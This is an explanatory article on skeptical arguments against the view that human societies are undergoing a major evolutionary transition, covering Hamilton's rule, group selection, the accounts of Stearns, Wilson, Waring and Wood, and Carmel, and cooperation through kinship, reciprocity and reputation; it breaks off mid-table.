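# Skeptical arguments against the view that human societies are undergoing a major evolutionary transition

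## What counts as a major evolutionary transition

A major evolutionary transition is one of the few events in the history of life that created a new level of organization or a new way of passing on information. In the origin of animals, the standard example, cells that once lived alone became parts of a body. Some biologists and social scientists think human societies are undergoing such a transition, or began one and stopped partway. Skeptics reply that people remain separate individuals, however closely they cooperate, and that the comparison with cells fails.

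The ancestors of animals were single cells, each of which fed itself and left its own descendants. Groups formed when daughter cells stayed attached after a division. In *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, La, Grochau-Wright and colleagues (2025) explain that a clump of cells might do better than a single cell because it can escape predators, swim faster, and give its inner cells a steadier environment. Later the cells specialized. Germ cells kept the ability to found a new generation, while somatic cells, which make up the rest of the body, took on tasks such as feeding and movement. A muscle cell has no descendants that outlive the body, so its genes reach the next generation only through the eggs or sperm it helps the body produce.

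Reproduction thus passed from the cell to the animal, and each cell's work came to serve the animal's reproduction instead of the cell's own. La and colleagues describe cancer as the same change in reverse, since tumor cells have gone back to multiplying for themselves, which harms the body. Biologists call the animal an evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that natural selection can act on it as a whole. A leg is not an evolutionary individual, because it has no offspring.

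### Two definitions

The usual list of major transitions goes back to the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who published a book and a short article on the subject in 1995. The article, *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995), described these events as changes in how living things store and transmit information. They also noticed that in many of the cases, things that used to copy themselves independently could afterwards do so only inside something bigger.

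The two criteria pick out different events, which matters for humans. The last of the eight transitions on the original list was the step from primate societies to human societies, with language as the new channel of information. Language clearly meets the information criterion. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* points out that it does not meet the other criterion, because no free-living creatures merged into a larger individual when people began to talk.

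Many biologists and philosophers work with a narrower idea, the transition in individuality, in which units that once reproduced on their own become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. The philosopher Okasha defends this choice in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a paper that shares its title with the 1995 book. The narrower definition avoids the unclear question of what counts as a new way of transmitting information, and it leaves a set of events similar enough that one theory might cover them all. It also shortens the list of transitions, excluding the genetic code, sex and language.

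Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, kept the double definition, which covers both new levels of individuality and new kinds of inheritance. He called it "a feature rather than a bug", and his reason deserves some weight, because the two tend to arrive together. For example, cells in a body could not specialize until a dividing liver cell could produce daughters that were also liver cells. He keeps human societies with language on his revised list and also credits them with a change in individuality, because people who are not kin cooperate on a large scale. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, likewise treat both processes as relevant to humans, but note that the two do not always coincide.

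Hardly anyone denies that language changed what people can pass on. The argument about human societies is over the narrower question of whether they are becoming individuals in their own right.

### Two conditions and two steps

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a major transition. The first is mutual dependence, meaning that the parts can no longer replicate outside the group. The second is negligible conflict within the group, so that biologists can treat it as a single organism that maximizes its own fitness, or success in leaving descendants.

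Neither condition has to be met perfectly. Animals still get cancer, and genes within one plant can still conflict, but West and colleagues require only that the conflict be small enough to ignore at the level of the group. Dependence always refers to a particular group. A male lion cannot breed without a lioness or live without zebras, and zebras cannot live without grass, but this does not make the savanna an organism. The lion itself meets the condition because its cells cannot replicate apart from it.

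Extreme self-sacrifice is not a condition for a major transition. Some bacteria burst and die, releasing substances that reduce the competition, but no one considers their colonies organisms. A group can therefore contain complete altruists and still be far from a transition. A transition also does not strictly require sterile members.

West and colleagues divide a major transition into two steps. Individuals first form a cooperative group. The group then becomes an integrated whole, usually as its members take on different tasks, become too specialized to manage alone, and evolve signals that coordinate their work. Among members of one species this order is fairly fixed, which limits how the first step can be explained. The advantages of having nerve cells and gut cells cannot be why cells first clumped together, because no cells were specialized yet.

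Many groups have taken only the first step. Cells of the slime mold *Dictyostelium* live singly for many generations and gather into a stalked fruiting body only under harsh conditions. They do not depend on the group, and cheats arise among them. Social aphids have almost no conflict, but the breeders can reproduce without the soldiers that defend them. In *Melipona* bees, queens and workers need each other, but between 5 and 14 percent of individuals compete to become queens, which harms the colony. West and colleagues judge that honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the higher termites meet both conditions, and that humans, like the slime molds, meet neither. A honeybee colony is the usual example of a superorganism, a group whose members work together so closely that it resembles a single organism. It also has a reproductive division of labor, in which some members reproduce and others do not.

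Okasha warns against assuming that the partial cases are early stages of transitions that will eventually finish. Intermediate levels of cooperation may be stable, and completed transitions may be rare accidents that needed unusual conditions. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, make a similar point about the many arrangements in nature that look like partial transitions. In a microbial film, for instance, the partners disperse and new ones assemble, so the film has no line of descent of its own on which selection could act, and it is unclear whether it could ever complete a transition.

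### Hamilton's rule

Explaining why the second step is so much harder than the first requires knowing when natural selection favors helping. In biology, an act is altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises someone else's. Intentions don't matter, so a sterile ant can count as altruistic. Such behavior seems as if it should die out, because those who help leave fewer offspring than those who only accept help.

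The British biologist William Hamilton found the way around this. A gene can spread by causing its bearer to help other bearers of the same gene, and relatives are the likeliest candidates. The measure of this is relatedness, written r, which is how much likelier than a random member of the population another individual is to carry the same gene. If C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, selection favors helping when

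rB > C.

Full siblings have r = 1/2, because for any gene that one got from a parent, the other had an even chance of getting the same copy. If the helper has one fewer child and the sibling has three more as a result, the act passes the test, because half of three is 1.5, which is more than one. For first cousins, r = 1/8. There is a 1/2 chance that the helper's copy of the gene came from the parent on the cousin's side, a 1/2 chance that this parent's sibling carries the same copy, and a 1/2 chance that the sibling passed it to the cousin. Three extra children for the cousin therefore count for only 0.375, and the gene for helping declines. The cousin would have to gain more than eight children for each one the helper gave up. When r = 0, no benefit is large enough unless the helper gets something back.

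Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, wrote that an animal following the rule would give its life to save more than two brothers, "but not for less". A year later, Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, used the name inclusive fitness for the quantity such an animal appears to maximize, which is the individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effect on that of others, weighted by relatedness. In the sibling example, the sum is −1 + (1/2 × 3), a gain of half a child.

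Kinship helps altruism evolve only because it brings altruists together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* illustrates this with a two-player game. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish players get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish player gets 20 and the altruist gets 0. If half the population is altruistic and partners meet at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish players 12.5, so altruism disappears. If players always meet their own type, the averages are 11 and 5, and altruism spreads. Anything that pairs altruists with each other often enough has the same effect, though in practice kinship is the most important cause.

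Hamilton's rule explains how a cooperative group can form, but not whether the group can become an individual, because selection can favor helping even when the members' interests diverge. West and colleagues consider a helper that can raise either some of another parent's young or some of its own. If it is equally related to both, each young animal contributes equally to passing on its genes, so it does best by doing whatever produces the most young, which is also best for the group. This condition holds in a clone, where every relatedness equals 1. It also holds in a family whose parents mate only with each other for life, since a full sibling is as likely as a child to carry a given gene.

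If the mother instead takes a new mate each season, the helper's younger siblings are half-siblings, with r = 1/4, while its own young would have r = 1/2. Suppose the helper can raise either three half-siblings or two young of its own. Helping would add three members to the group, but selection favors breeding, because 3 × 1/4 is less than 2 × 1/2. Selection would favor helping again if it yielded five half-siblings. But in other cases the helper's genetic interests would still conflict with the group's, which is why West and colleagues hold that a large benefit cannot make up for low relatedness in a transition, even though it can in Hamilton's rule. Consistent with this, complex bodies have evolved only from cells that stayed together as clones, and insect societies with a worker caste only from families with lifelong monogamy or asexual reproduction.

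Groups can also suppress conflict by force. Honeybee workers destroy other workers' eggs so efficiently that a worker gains little by laying. West and colleagues regard such effective policing as an exception among transitions within a species. Policing tends to bring diminishing returns, so selection usually favors less than complete control.

Biologists still disagree about how much conflict had to be overcome in major transitions. Jacobus Boomsma has argued that there was essentially none. He thinks transitions begin only in closed families, when helpers commit irreversibly to helping, and never in open societies whose members can mate with outsiders. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, agrees about the first multicellular clones, because they were too small to have accumulated many mutations. Insects seem different to him, because even in a monogamous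 family a daughter may gain by replacing the founding queen. If Boomsma is right, an open society is not an early stage of a transition, however cooperative it becomes.

### Selection between groups

Group selection is natural selection that arises from differences in success between groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of vervet monkeys, which draw attention to themselves by calling out when they see a predator. Silent monkeys do better than callers within a troop, but a troop with many callers may survive where a troop with few callers dies out. If the difference between troops is large enough, calling spreads. Darwin suggested something like this for human tribes whose members were ready to die for each other, and biologists have argued ever since about how often it happens and whether it is a separate process.

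Cultural group selection is the process by which some groups' norms and institutions spread at the expense of other groups'. These are learned, so no gene needs to change. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* describes several routes: a group may conquer its neighbors or outgrow them, or its neighbors may imitate its customs or move in and join it. Proponents expect groups to remain culturally distinct even where they would not remain genetically distinct. Migration blurs the genetic differences between groups, but migrants may adopt the customs of the place where they settle, as *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* explains.

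### Three skeptical claims

Skeptics give three reasons to doubt that human societies are undergoing a major transition, and people often confuse them. The first is that individual incentives fully explain human cooperation, without any need for group-level explanations: people help relatives, partners who will return the help, and onlookers whose good opinion is useful to them. The second is that group selection, when applied to human societies, is only a metaphor for what happens to individuals and their ideas. The third is that human societies lack the features that accepted transitions share, whatever makes people cooperate.

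Someone can hold any of these without the others. Even if incentives explain everything people do for one another, it doesn't follow that societies cannot be individuals. Inclusive fitness also explains the honeybee worker, and the honeybee colony is still a superorganism. Birch notes in *Social Revolution* that an earlier book by Bourke explains every stage of the accepted transitions through the inclusive fitness of the parts, without using group selection. A reader convinced by Bourke could reject group selection entirely and still believe in transitions, even a human one. The appeal to incentives doesn't commit anyone to the charge of metaphor either, since group selection might be a real force in microbes but unnecessary for explaining people.

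Skeptics need not believe that incentives explain human cooperation to argue that the term "major transition" is only a metaphor when applied to human societies. If someone gives anonymously to a stranger merely out of a habit picked up from a parent, the gift may bring the giver no return and still have nothing to do with competition between groups.

One can accept cultural group selection and still reject the claim that humans are undergoing a major transition. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025), which is critical of both ideas, notes that competition between the cultures of forager bands would not by itself make a band a new kind of individual. Proof that warfare between tribes had spread a willingness to die for the tribe would count against the view that incentives are enough to explain cooperation. It would not establish a transition, because the members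 of those tribes would still have had children of their own.

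## The claim that human societies are partway through a transition

In the best-known version of the claim, Stearns (2007) asked in *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition from individual to group?* whether humans had begun to turn from individuals into parts of something larger and then stopped. Other scholars have since argued that the transition is mostly complete, is speeding up, or has barely begun.

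### Stearns's unfinished transition

Stephen Stearns, an evolutionary biologist at Yale, thought that culture had favored people who cooperated with their group. According to *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023), he thought that as groups grew and came to depend on each other, people acquired loyalties to several groups at once, and culture stopped favoring devotion to any one of them. For example, a person may have loyalties to an employer, a church and relatives in three different countries.

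In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) mention two more of his obstacles. Migration mixes genes between groups, and selection between groups has little effect when the groups are genetically similar. Trade makes groups depend on each other, which he also expected to weaken selection between them.

In the plan for a book, *Hierarchical Selection and the Human Condition*, Stearns puts the turning point at the rise of farming, 300 to 500 generations ago. Farming brought people who had lived in small groups of close relatives into large groups of distant ones. He asks whether this blocked a transition that had been moving from the individual through the family to the larger group. It might have, under Hamilton's rule, because helping is favored only when its benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds its cost. If the average relatedness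 between neighbors fell from 1/8 to 1/100, the benefit of helping a neighbor would have to exceed 100 times the cost, rather than 8 times.

Stearns's version is the most cautious of those discussed here. According to the summary of a lecture from his Yale course (*Lecture 22* in the teaching catalog MERLOT), it is a "distinct possibility" that humans are partway through a transition, and the conflict between individual and group may explain some of the tensions of modern life.

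### Wilson's argument from suppression

The biologist David Sloan Wilson thinks the transition happened early in human evolution and went much further. In *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions*, Wilson, Van Vugt and O'Gorman start from the same conflict as in the vervet monkeys' alarm calls, where altruism puts an individual at a disadvantage within its group but helps the group compete with others. Since the 1960s, biologists had generally assumed that selection within groups almost always outweighs selection between them. Wilson argues that humans found ways to weaken selection within groups.

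In a made-up example of how this could work, one group of 100 people has 80 cooperators and 20 free riders, and another has 20 cooperators and 80 free riders. In the first group, each cooperator leaves 1.6 offspring and each free rider leaves 2.6. In the second, where there is less cooperation to benefit from, the figures are 0.4 and 1.4. In total, the cooperators leave 136 offspring and the free riders 164, so the share of cooperators falls from 50 to 45 percent.

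Now suppose each group forces its free riders to share their gains, which shrinks the gap between free riders and cooperators from one offspring to a quarter but leaves the group's total unchanged. Cooperators leave 1.75 offspring in the first group and 1 in the second, while free riders leave 2 and 1.25. Free riders still leave more offspring in both groups, but the share of cooperators in the whole population rises to 53 percent. The first group outgrows the second by as much as before, so cooperation spreads only because the differences within the groups shrank.

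Wilson thinks early humans did something like this. In *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022), an essay on the website Prosocial World, he discusses Paul Bingham's suggestion that it started with throwing. Humans throw far better than other primates, and a group that could drive off predators with stones could also use them against a bully. Christopher Boehm had proposed a more general idea, guarded egalitarianism, in which members of a band jointly prevent anyone from dominating the rest. Wilson and colleagues write that hunter-gatherers easily notice selfish behavior, talk about it, and punish it with little sacrifice.

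Punishment alone would not have been enough. If the two groups in the example had started with 55 and 45 cooperators, cooperation would still have declined with the same amount of sharing, because the groups would have been too similar. *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017) points out that enforcing norms also makes a group more uniform and more different from other groups. War can then turn even small differences between groups into large differences in survival.

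Once selection between groups became stronger than selection within them, it could favor abilities that are useful only among people who trust each other. Wilson puts cooperation before intelligence, whereas many accounts of human evolution treat cooperation as a result of intelligence. In his view, the suppression of bullying required no new mental abilities, and it allowed language, teaching and even pointing to evolve. Much later, farming societies grew larger through selection between groups with different cultures.

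Wilson and colleagues find three hallmarks of a major transition in humans. The transition was rare, since it happened only once among primates, just as all the highly social insects trace back to about 15 origins. It had enormous consequences, as humans spread over the globe and eliminated many other species. It was also incomplete, because people still get ahead at the expense of others in their group, though even animals' bodies contain genes that spread at the expense of the rest.

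The third hallmark is weak evidence of a transition, because a group that never went through one would also have internal conflict. The amount of conflict that remains is more informative, and West and colleagues require it to be small enough for biologists to ignore. Wilson makes a weaker claim about humans. He accepts the description of human groups as "crude superorganisms", a phrase favored by Peter Richerson, a pioneer in the study of cultural evolution, and agrees that they are far less unified than bodies or beehives.

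Wilson also cites his own experiment on group thinking, which was based on the game of 20 questions. Groups did better than individuals, and their advantage was larger for harder words. How well members played alone did not predict how well their group did. The result shows that people can solve problems together that they could not solve separately, but it does not show that selection between groups produced this ability.

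### Waring and Wood's double transition

If Stearns is right that the mixing of genes holds back the transition, a version that does not depend on genes would avoid the problem. Timothy Waring, who works on economics and sustainability at the University of Maine, and the ecologist Zachary Wood argue for such a version, in which culture is replacing genes as the main way humans inherit what they need to survive. Because members of a group share much of their culture, Waring and Wood expect this change in inheritance to change individuality too.

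The first part of the argument is that culture adapts faster. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, use a formula from animal and plant breeding:

change in a trait per year = h² × S / G.

Here h² is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inheritance. S measures how far the individuals who pass the trait on differ from the average, and G is the time between generations in years. G is two or three decades for genes, but for culture it is the time between learning something and teaching it, which can be seconds. If h² and S were the same, a farming method passed on after one year would change 25 times as fast as a gene passed on after 25 years. S may also be larger for culture, because learners can choose to imitate the most successful people. Whether h² is higher or lower for culture is less certain, because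 people copy each other less accurately than cells copy DNA, but teachers can correct mistakes.

The second part is that culture favors traits held by groups. Only one member has to invent a tool if the others can learn to make it, so a problem may take less effort per person to solve in a group. In Oceania, islands with more people had more complex technology. Farming made the first farmers less healthy, yet well-armed farming states spread over most of the world. The two authors take this as a sign that groups can succeed even when their average member becomes worse off.

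Waring and Wood then ask whether genes or culture has usually had more influence over the other. Genes seem to have set the limits at first, since stone tools stayed much the same for nearly two million years. Later, culture began to drive genetic change. Dairy farming spread together with the ability to digest milk as an adult, and models suggest that the brain tripled in size partly because a larger brain could store more useful culture. Waring and Wood think a third pattern is now taking over, which they call cultural preemption, in which people solve a problem by cultural means before genes can adapt to it. For example, cesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, and have slightly raised the chance that a daughter born this way will need one herself.

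This evidence is good support for the claim about inheritance but weaker support for the claim about individuality. A cesarean requires hospitals, training and medical research, so the patient depends on a large society. But the hospital does not reproduce, and the child still inherits its genes from two parents.

Waring and Wood reply to Stearns that if culture carries the information that matters, groups need to differ in culture, and it makes little difference whether they differ in genes. They cite a genetic study of the descendants of the Kuba kingdom in Africa, where the founding of a state increased mixing between previously separate groups. A kingdom can thus become a stronger competitor while the genetic boundaries inside it disappear. People may also belong to several groups at once, and one culture can replace another without anyone dying. In their 2021 article, they concluded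 that the transition was "ongoing and accelerating".

The later paper proposes two numbers for tracking the transition. TP is culture's share of the variation in people's traits that culture and genes together explain. If culture accounted for 30 percent of the variation in some trait and genes for 20 percent, TP would be 0.6. Tω is the share of variation in fitness that lies between groups. It would be 0 if every society had the same average fitness, and 1 if societies differed but everyone within a society had equal fitness.

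In the first of three stages, culture is new and both numbers, TP and Tω, are close to 0. Both rise sharply in the second stage, as genes and culture reinforce each other. In the third, preemption dominates and both numbers approach 1. The transition is complete when groups control their members' reproduction and begin to reproduce as groups. Waring and Wood estimate that humans recently entered the third stage and are still far from completing the transition. They support this estimate with examples rather than measured values of TP and Tω. They also concede that genes still have an "overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits and that fitness still varies greatly within societies.

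Three of their six predictions concern inheritance:

- Harmful genetic traits will accumulate as medicine protects people from their effects.
- Selection will act less strongly against people who have no children, while groups take more control of reproduction, child-rearing and education.
- People will identify less with their family and more with a cultural group.

The other three concern individuality:

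- People will hand over more of what keeps them alive to groups, as when a household connects to the municipal water supply.
- Groups will become better integrated, with firmer boundaries and better ways of settling internal conflicts.
- Groups will become more different from each other.

Several of these predictions would not distinguish the theory from its rivals. For example, a skeptic would also expect more people to have piped water as countries grow richer. The prediction that boundaries will become firmer is riskier, because Stearns's argument suggests that migration, trade and divided loyalties blur them. But Waring and Wood say that no one can easily predict which kind of group will matter most, so evidence that nations were losing influence could still fit the theory if companies or religions were gaining it.

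*BioScience* published their theory in 2025. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring asks readers whether their genes or the country they live in matters more for their lives. Many would say the country matters more for income or health, but a theory of evolutionary transitions is about fitness, and the 2021 article itself mentions that culture can lower fertility at the expense of people's genes. The two researchers plan to build mathematical models and collect data over the long term, and they think any societal "superorganisms" would emerge only in the far future.

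### Carmel's three measures

The environmental scientist Yohay Carmel looked for signs of a transition in the historical record. In earlier work with Ayelet Shavit, he had compared the origins of multicellular organisms and insect colonies and found that both followed a similar course. Carmel applies the same three measures to the last 12,000 years of human history:

- **Size** is the number of people in the largest polity, meaning a tribe, city-state, nation or empire.
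- **Specialization** is roughly the number of different occupations.
- **Inseparability** is the inability of individuals or small subgroups to leave and survive in complete isolation from every society.

The largest polity grew about ten-million-fold, from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Nejad Kourki interprets Carmel's account as having six steps, the last of them tentative. The table lists these steps and adds Carmel's figures.

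| Step | Approximate date | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From forager bands to early settlements in the Levant | 15,000–12,000 years ago | A few thousand across a network of settlements | 2–4 |
| First small towns, such as Jericho and Çatalhöyük | 10,300–8,500 years ago | 2,000–3,500 in a town | No sign of an increase |
| City-states in Mesopotamia | From 5,800 years ago | 90,000 in Uruk and its hinterland | More than 10 |
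| First kingdoms, beginning with unified Egypt | From 5,100 years ago | 0.9 million | More than 60 in later Egyptian texts |
| Empires, beginning with Achaemenid Persia | From 2,500 years ago | 17–35 million | Several hundred in the Roman Empire |
| A global network | Today | 7.9 billion | More than 5,000 in one US list |

Inseparability is harder to document, and Carmel has no data on how often groups broke away in the distant past. He still considers it reasonable to treat city-states and the societies that followed as almost completely inseparable. A few members of a forager band could leave and start again, because most foragers had most of the skills they needed, but potters or clerks from Uruk could not. In his view, inseparability also changed selection, because a person who cannot leave a society shares its fate.

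Carmel records only new highs in size and leaves out collapses, which makes the rise look smoother than it was. His early figures also mix networks of settlements with single towns. The trend is still far too large for such errors to explain. It is harder to tell whether the trend indicates a transition, and Carmel acknowledges that each of his measures could rise for other reasons.

Carmel also reports a difference that skeptics often cite. In cells and insects, the first specialization is between those that reproduce and those that do not, and it appears in groups of only hundreds. Human societies of a few thousand already have other specializations, but even a society of more than a billion has not developed this one. Drawing on the biologist Eva Jablonka, he argues that genetic transitions require some units to die out and others to leave more offspring, whereas a society can change when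 its members change their behavior. If so, human societies do not need a separate group of members to reproduce. But they then lack one of the similarities that made the comparison with cells and bees persuasive.

Carmel thinks the transition is in an "embryonic phase" because polities still rise and collapse quickly. He predicts that social control will increase and that states will meet more of their members' basic needs. Researchers could roughly measure the second by counting government ministries. He also expects courts to rule for the state in a growing share of its disputes with individuals, and climate to have less influence on population size because people's lives will depend more on how their society is doing. Extra ministries could simply be a result of wealth. Court records would be more informative, since people in rich societies might instead win more rights against the state.

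### How the versions differ

| | What has changed | What is becoming the individual | How far the change has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stearns | Culture favored cooperation, then farming lowered relatedness | A group larger than the family | Perhaps stalled partway |
| Wilson and colleagues | Genes, through selection between groups, and later culture | The hunter-gatherer group, and later larger societies | Mostly in the distant past, but incomplete |
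| Waring and Wood | The main form of inheritance, from genes to culture | Cultural groups of no fixed size or kind | Accelerating, but far from complete |
| Carmel | The organization of society, through culture and technology | The polity, or possibly a global network | In an embryonic phase |

In another version, Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann give the leading role to institutions. The theme issue that Carmel and colleagues introduce includes a proposal that bands and their traditions became individuals, called "socionts", at least half a million years ago. In the same issue, Krall traces the change to the economics of farming and describes today's global economy as the superorganism.

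An objection to one of these views may not apply to another. Genetic mixing between groups is a problem for anyone who relies on genetic group selection, but Waring and Wood expect it. If people cooperate only because it benefits them as individuals, Wilson loses his main reason for invoking selection between groups, while Carmel's counts of people and occupations stay the same. If cultural group selection is only a metaphor, Waring and Wood lose the link between their two transitions, though culture might still be overtaking genes. People everywhere still have children of their own, which is a difficulty for all four accounts. Stearns can accommodate it most easily because he never assumed that the transition would finish.

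## Kinship, reciprocity and reputation as a sufficient explanation

Scholars who explain human cooperation by competition between groups usually start by observing that people make sacrifices for others. Skeptics doubt that most of these are sacrifices in the biological sense, arguing that helping usually leaves the helper or the helper's family better off.

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Levin 2019) divides the benefits of helping into indirect ones, which go to relatives who share the helper's genes, and direct ones, which eventually come back to the helper. Biologists count helping as cooperation only if it evolved because of its effect on the recipient. Cows help flies by producing the dung in which flies lay their eggs, but this isn't cooperation, because cows didn't evolve to produce dung for that reason.

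The biologists Stuart West, Claire El Mouden and Andy Gardner wrote *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans* (2011) because biologists and social scientists, working largely apart, had misunderstood when natural selection can favor cooperation. The word "altruism" easily causes such confusion, because in biology an act of pure kindness is not altruistic if it leaves the giver with more surviving offspring.

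### Real and imagined kin

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that two old ideas from biology, nepotism and reciprocity, explain a vast amount of human cooperation once we allow for the complexity of the human mind. Nepotism follows from Hamilton's rule. Pinker (2012) points out in *The False Allure of Group Selection* that people are far more likely to feed relatives, live near them, take risks for them, give them organs and leave them money than to do the same for other people.

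People cannot see genes, so they recognize relatives by cues such as growing up together, and unrelated people can imitate these cues. Pinker uses this to explain loyalty to fictive kin, unrelated people whom others treat as relatives. Soldiers call each other brothers in arms, monks and trade unionists belong to brotherhoods, and citizens have a fatherland or a mother country. Pinker argues that people would not need these myths and rituals if they had a basic instinct of loyalty to the group.

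The argument has some force, but leaders who want loyalty might use the language of the family even if people also had a separate instinct for groups. Fictive kinship is also a difficult case for the claim that cooperation benefits cooperators or their relatives, since under Hamilton's rule selection does not favor dying for an unrelated soldier. Pinker explains that the feeling evolved because it usually benefited real relatives, and that people now sometimes feel it toward non-relatives. Skeptics therefore need to show only that a tendency to help benefited helpers or their relatives on average while it was evolving. This is easier to defend than the claim that every kind act does so today, but harder to test.

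### When returning a favor pays

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that selection can favor helping an unrelated individual who is likely to help in return. Biologists now call this direct reciprocity. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, Trivers thought it would work if the helper lost little compared with what the recipient gained, if the partners were likely to meet again, and if they trusted each other. He also saw that the partners face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

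*Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes the simplest version, the donation game. In each round, each player can help the other, which raises the other's payoff by b and lowers the helper's by c. If both help, each gains b − c. If they play only one round, neither has a reason to help.

Now suppose that after each round there is a chance w of another. A player who follows the strategy tit for tat helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two such players help each other for as long as the game lasts, and each can expect

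(b − c) + w(b − c) + w²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − w).

A player who always defects against tit for tat gains b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore pays better if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round must exceed one third for reciprocal helping to do better than defecting. If the chance is one half, the game lasts two rounds on average, and two players who help each other earn 4 each, while a defector earns 3. If it is one quarter, the helpers earn only about 2.7 each, less than the defector's 3. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of another round in place of relatedness.

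The condition determines when cooperation can last among people who already practice it, but starting it can be harder. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors helps each partner once and gets nothing back. If pairs form at random and the chance of another round is 0.9, tit for tat does better than defection once about one person in 18 plays it. If the chance is 0.5, half the population must play it. Family groups could have supplied the first cooperators, since relatives have another reason to help each other.

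In Pinker's account, emotions guide people's cooperation, so they don't need to do these sums. Gratitude leads people to repay help, anger leads them to stop helping cheats, and guilt leads cheats to make amends with partners they still need.

### Reputation and the choice of partners

Many human exchanges involve people who will never meet again. Indirect reciprocity can still support cooperation if someone who helps a stranger later receives help from others who have heard about it. Language makes this much easier, because people can ask how a stranger has treated others instead of finding out for themselves.

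A similar calculation gives the condition. Suppose that in each round everyone has one chance to give help and one chance to receive it, and that people help everyone except those they know to be defectors. A helper pays c and receives b, for a gain of b − c. A defector pays nothing and receives b only from people who have not heard the gossip. If q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, the defector can expect (1 − q)b. Helping therefore pays better if

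b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b.

With the same numbers as before, helping earns more than defecting only if people know their partner's reputation more than a third of the time. If they know it half the time, a helper earns 2 per round and a defector 1.5. If they know it only a quarter of the time, the defector earns 2.25, which is more than the helper.

This calculation assumes that gossip is accurate and that everyone interprets it the same way. Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben because she knows he cheated someone. Carla, who has heard nothing about Ben, sees Ana refuse and so refuses to help her. Dan then thinks badly of Carla. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) describes how such disagreements can make cooperation collapse even when everyone follows the same moral rule. It also examines whether the rules are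 more robust when people are somewhat generous in judging or helping others.

Even a crude reputation can lead selfish people to cooperate. In a model from *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), people know only whether a partner's record is clear or stigmatized, and partners never meet again. Selfish old people defect because they have no future to protect. Selfish young people may cooperate so that they enter old age with a clear record. Under some conditions the model has three possible equilibria, and in the middle one, cooperation is lower when a larger share of the population is honest by nature.

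Reputation matters more when people can choose their partners. If a hunter takes more than a fair share of the meat, the others don't have to punish anyone, since they can hunt with someone else next time. If the extra meat is worth 2 units but the hunter loses three later invitations worth 1 unit each, the hunter ends up 1 unit worse off. Competition can also raise the standard, because a fair partner may lose out to a generous one. People then have a reason to exaggerate their generosity and to check whether others are exaggerating theirs. Pinker notes that actually being generous is one convincing way to pass such checks.

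*Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* reports experiments in which people cooperated much more when they could choose partners by reputation, in both smaller and larger groups. But computer simulations suggest that reputation-based cooperation evolves less easily as groups grow. The two findings are compatible because the experiments added a separate stage for choosing partners, whereas the simulations followed strategies over many generations.

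Pinker thinks people's concern with reputation counts against group selection. If people had evolved to serve the group, he would not expect them to care so much about their image, since those who inflate their reputations take more from the group than they give. Wilson could reply that gossip is one way groups keep selfish members under control. Concern with reputation is therefore good evidence that incentives matter, but weaker evidence that selection between groups played no part.

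### Generosity to strangers

*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives an everyday example that kinship, reciprocity and reputation don't seem to explain. A traveler tips a waiter in a foreign country and never plans to return. The waiter is not a relative, will never have the chance to return the favor, and knows none of the traveler's friends. People also give money to anonymous strangers in laboratory games. Such findings encouraged theories that selection between groups, genetic or cultural, had made people generous.

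Delton, Krasnow and colleagues argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (2011) that reciprocity alone could have produced this generosity, because people can never be sure they won't meet again. Suppose helping a stranger means giving up 1 unit of benefit, the chance of meeting again is 0.1, and a lasting relationship would be worth 20 units. If the relationship can't start without help, helping brings an average return of 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, twice what the helper gives up. Someone who always refused to help strangers would therefore do worse on average than someone who always helped, even though refusing is the better choice in the nine out of ten encounters that are never repeated.

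The researchers tested the idea in simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. In each generation, the program paired agents at random to play either a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or a series of rounds. Agents did not know which they faced. They saw only a number that tended to be higher in repeated games, much as a local accent might suggest that a stranger lives nearby. They then chose between tit for tat and constant defection. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring on average, who inherited their parent's tendencies with occasional small mutations.

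In one set of simulations, agents drew the best possible conclusion from the evidence, but their willingness to act on that conclusion could evolve. At first, they almost always defected when they believed a game was one-shot. In the examples below, half of all games were one-shot, and the recipient of help gained three times what the helper lost.

| Chance that an agent who believes the game is one-shot is wrong | Average length of repeated games | How often agents with this belief evolved to cooperate |
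|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
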